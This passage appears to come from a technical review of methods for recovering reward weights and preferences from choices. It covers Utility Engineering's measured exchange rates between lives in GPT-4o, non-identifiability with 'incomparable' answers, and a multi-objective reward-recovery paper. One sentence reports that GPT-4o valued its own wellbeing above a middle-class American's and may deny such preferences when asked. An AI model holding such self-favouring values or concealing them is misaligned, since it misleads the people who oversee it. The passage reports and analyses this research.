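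A narrow distribution can also be misleading, because the method describes each weight by a separate bell curve and ignores correlations between the weights. Suppose two features always have the same value, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the observer measures the sum 99 times with an error of 1, the exact standard deviation of each weight is 0.71. The best approximation with separate curves gives 0.10, which is too small because the measurements don't show how the sum is divided between the two weights.

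The distribution can still help flag unusual text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and found that the variance of the recovered reward separated the affected outputs from clean ones much better than a toxicity score did. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with the distance of a text's features from the training data. Part of this correlation follows from the method, since the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features.

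The experiment can't show whether the recovered weights are right, because the toxicity classifier is a separate neural network that probably isn't a weighted sum of the features and so has no true weights to compare them with. The classifier also provides only one reward, so there is no trade-off between objectives to recover. Bou and colleagues leave settings with several objectives to future work.

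### Only the finished model's choices

Outsiders often have neither the reference model nor the reward scores, so they can only ask the finished model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of events, such as a 10 percent fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. Each model read two descriptions and had to reply with only "A" or "B" to indicate which it preferred.

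To turn the replies into numbers, Mazeika and colleagues used a random-utility model, which adds independent random shocks to the values, like the economists' model of the commuter. Here the shocks follow normal distributions, and each outcome can have its own amount of noise. If outcome x has a mean value of μ_x and a variance of σ_x², the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

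where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

More capable models fitted this description better. Among the largest ones, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The values also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. On these questions, the largest models named their highest-valued option a little over 60 percent of the time.

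To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues described outcomes as amounts of one good, such as a number of lives in one country, and fitted a curve to the values of each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X.

"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan, and roughly 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist's. The paper also concludes that the model valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and notes that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked outright.

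The logarithm strongly affects these numbers. If two goods have the same slope a, the model is indifferent when the ratio of the amounts is exp((b_X − b_Y)/a), where b_X − b_Y is the gap in value between equal amounts of the two goods. If the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.5 means that the model chooses X over Y about 69 percent of the time.

| Slope a | Implied exchange rate |
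|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 |

The preference between equal amounts is the same in every row, but the strength of the model's response to the numbers changes. A model therefore gets an extreme exchange rate if it slightly favors one country's name and its choices depend little on whether a description mentions 10 lives or 100.

If the slopes differ, the exchange rate varies with the quantity. With slopes of 0.6 and 0.5 and equal intercepts, 10 units of the first good are worth about 16 of the second, but 1,000 units are worth about 4,000.

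Mazeika and colleagues report that the curves fit closely, and they dropped goods that fit poorly. Where the model's choices show directly that it is indifferent between 10 American lives and 1 Japanese life, that result doesn't depend on the curve, but its implications for other decisions do. One agent might count each Japanese life as 10 American ones and value the total. Another might value lives in each country by a separate logarithmic curve and add the two values when an outcome involves both. If the slopes are equal, both agents can rank all single-country outcomes identically.

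The two agents would disagree about some combined outcomes. Suppose 100 people in each country are already safe, and the agent can save either 10 more Americans or 5 more Japanese. The first agent saves the Japanese, because it counts them as 50 Americans. The second saves the Americans, because a 10 percent increase adds more to a logarithm than a 5 percent increase. An observer who sees only choices between amounts of a single good can't tell these agents apart.

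### Wording, order and the origin of a preference

A language model's reply can depend on details unrelated to the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and a smaller version questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and after long extracts of code. The values correlated strongly across all these variations.

This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but exchange rates are more sensitive to small changes in the values. The values run from about −3 to 3, so changing one of them by 0.2 hardly affects the correlation over a long list. At a slope of 0.2, the same change multiplies an exchange rate by 2.7.

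A model's answer can also depend on the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the counts, so a model that always replied "A" would come out as indifferent between everything. This prevents a habit from looking like a preference, but it can also make the fit treat a firm preference as a weak one. If a model replies "A" out of habit 80 percent of the time and otherwise always picks x, the combined share for x is only 60 percent.

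Even a stable preference need not come from the training objective. A trained model's choices combine the reference model's tendencies with the effect of the rewards, according to the log-ratio formula. If GPT-4o chose one country as often as its reference model did, the rewards would have had no net effect on that choice. Mazeika and colleagues warn against equating a model's values with the reward model that developers used to train it. They suspect that large models have similar values because the models learned from overlapping text.

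The forced choice also prevents the model from replying that neither outcome is better. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) cites the game theorist Robert Aumann's 1962 argument that making people decide between two options violates their rationality if they can't choose between them. The paper is about human experts, but the same doubt applies to a language model that must reply "A" or "B".

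### When "neither" is an answer

Drago and colleagues let an expert comparing two runs of an agent give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. The observer knows the number of objectives but not the runs' scores on them, which are weighted sums of known features with unknown weights.

Let δ list how much better the first run is on each of the d objectives. The model gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of a score.

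| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | half the sum of δ |
| Second is better | minus half the sum of δ |
| Equally good | a constant |
| Incomparable | a constant + s√d × the standard deviation of δ |

The number s measures how readily the expert reports a conflict. The probabilities depend on δ only through its sum and its spread, so the data can't exclude any change to the objectives that preserves both. Drago and colleagues prove which changes these are, assuming that the comparisons cover enough different combinations of features.

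The observer can't tell sharply opposed objectives from mildly opposed ones because s, the expert's sensitivity to conflict, is unknown. Suppose the true differences are (4, −2). Halving each number's distance from their average gives (2.5, −0.5), which has the same sum and half the spread. An expert with these differences and twice the sensitivity would give exactly the same answers.

The other changes depend on the number of objectives. With two, the observer can't tell which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the objectives leave the answers unchanged. For example, the differences (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and the same spread, so the observer can't distinguish a large gain on the first objective alone from a small loss on it with gains on the other two.

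An observer who puts weights w on the recovered objectives is therefore using different weights on the true ones. If e is the vector of equal weights, the weights on the true objectives are

e + c × Uᵀ(w − e),

where U is the unknown rotation or relabeling and c is the unknown factor by which the recovered objectives shrink the conflict. With two objectives, c = 0.5 and the labels the right way round, weights of (0.8, 0.2) act as (0.65, 0.35), so an intended exchange rate of 4 becomes about 1.9. With three objectives and the change that turns (3, 0, 0) into (−1, 2, 2), weights in the ratio 2:1:1 act as 1:2.5:2.5. Putting all the weight on the first recovered objective is worse, since it gives the true first objective a weight of −1/3.

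Equal weights are safe because they stay equal under all of these changes. If the recovered objectives don't exaggerate the conflict (c is at most 1), weights close enough to equal also lead to policies that are Pareto-optimal for the true objectives. With three objectives, this holds for weights less than about 0.41 from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The weights 2:1:1 are within that distance, so they lead to a sensible compromise, but not the one the observer meant to choose.

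These results apply to one particular model of the expert. Drago and colleagues conjecture that having four possible answers always limits how many objectives an observer can recover. In other methods they cite, the expert makes a separate comparison on each objective. This requires more from the expert but rules out the rotations, because each answer concerns a single objective.

### A claim to recover the rewards as well

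In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) aim to infer hidden rewards with several components from comparisons in which a person only picks the better option. They suggest using their theory to balance helpfulness and harmlessness in language models.

The identification theorem concerns an easier problem, in which the observer already knows each option's vector return, meaning its score on each objective. The theorem assumes that a person prefers options with a higher weighted sum of these scores, with logistic noise. The observer fits the weights by logistic regression on the differences between the options' vector returns. The algorithm likewise takes the whole reward vector as given. Without the scores, any combination of rewards and weights with the same weighted sum would explain the choices equally well.

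An observer who has the scores can plausibly recover the weights. The theorem requires the differences between options to vary in every direction, which rules out objectives that always move together. Cherukuri and Lala acknowledge that this condition may fail when people compare similar options, and that real preferences may not be linear. Their bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to the number of objectives divided by the square of the allowed error.

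They also claim to recover a whole set of weight vectors, which could describe people with different priorities. Their definition of success is weaker than this suggests, because it requires every recovered weight vector to be close to a true one but allows true ones to be missed. If half the people have weights of (0.9, 0.1) and half have (0.1, 0.9), a method that finds only the first group's weights meets the definition. The proof also relies on fitting subsets of the data chosen to cover the extreme weight vectors, but the observer may not know which comparisons come from which people.

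In their main experiment, Cherukuri and Lala simulate a thermostat with three temperatures, three actions and two objectives, energy efficiency and comfort. The simulated person had weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and the average recovered weights were 0.232 and 0.768. The ratio of the energy weight to the comfort weight therefore fell from 0.43 to 0.30, an error of about 30 percent, although the cosine similarity between the two weight vectors was 0.994 and Cherukuri and Lala describe the recovery as high fidelity. Ordinary logistic regression with a single weight vector did almost as well as their method, with an average total error in the weights of 0.139 compared with 0.136.
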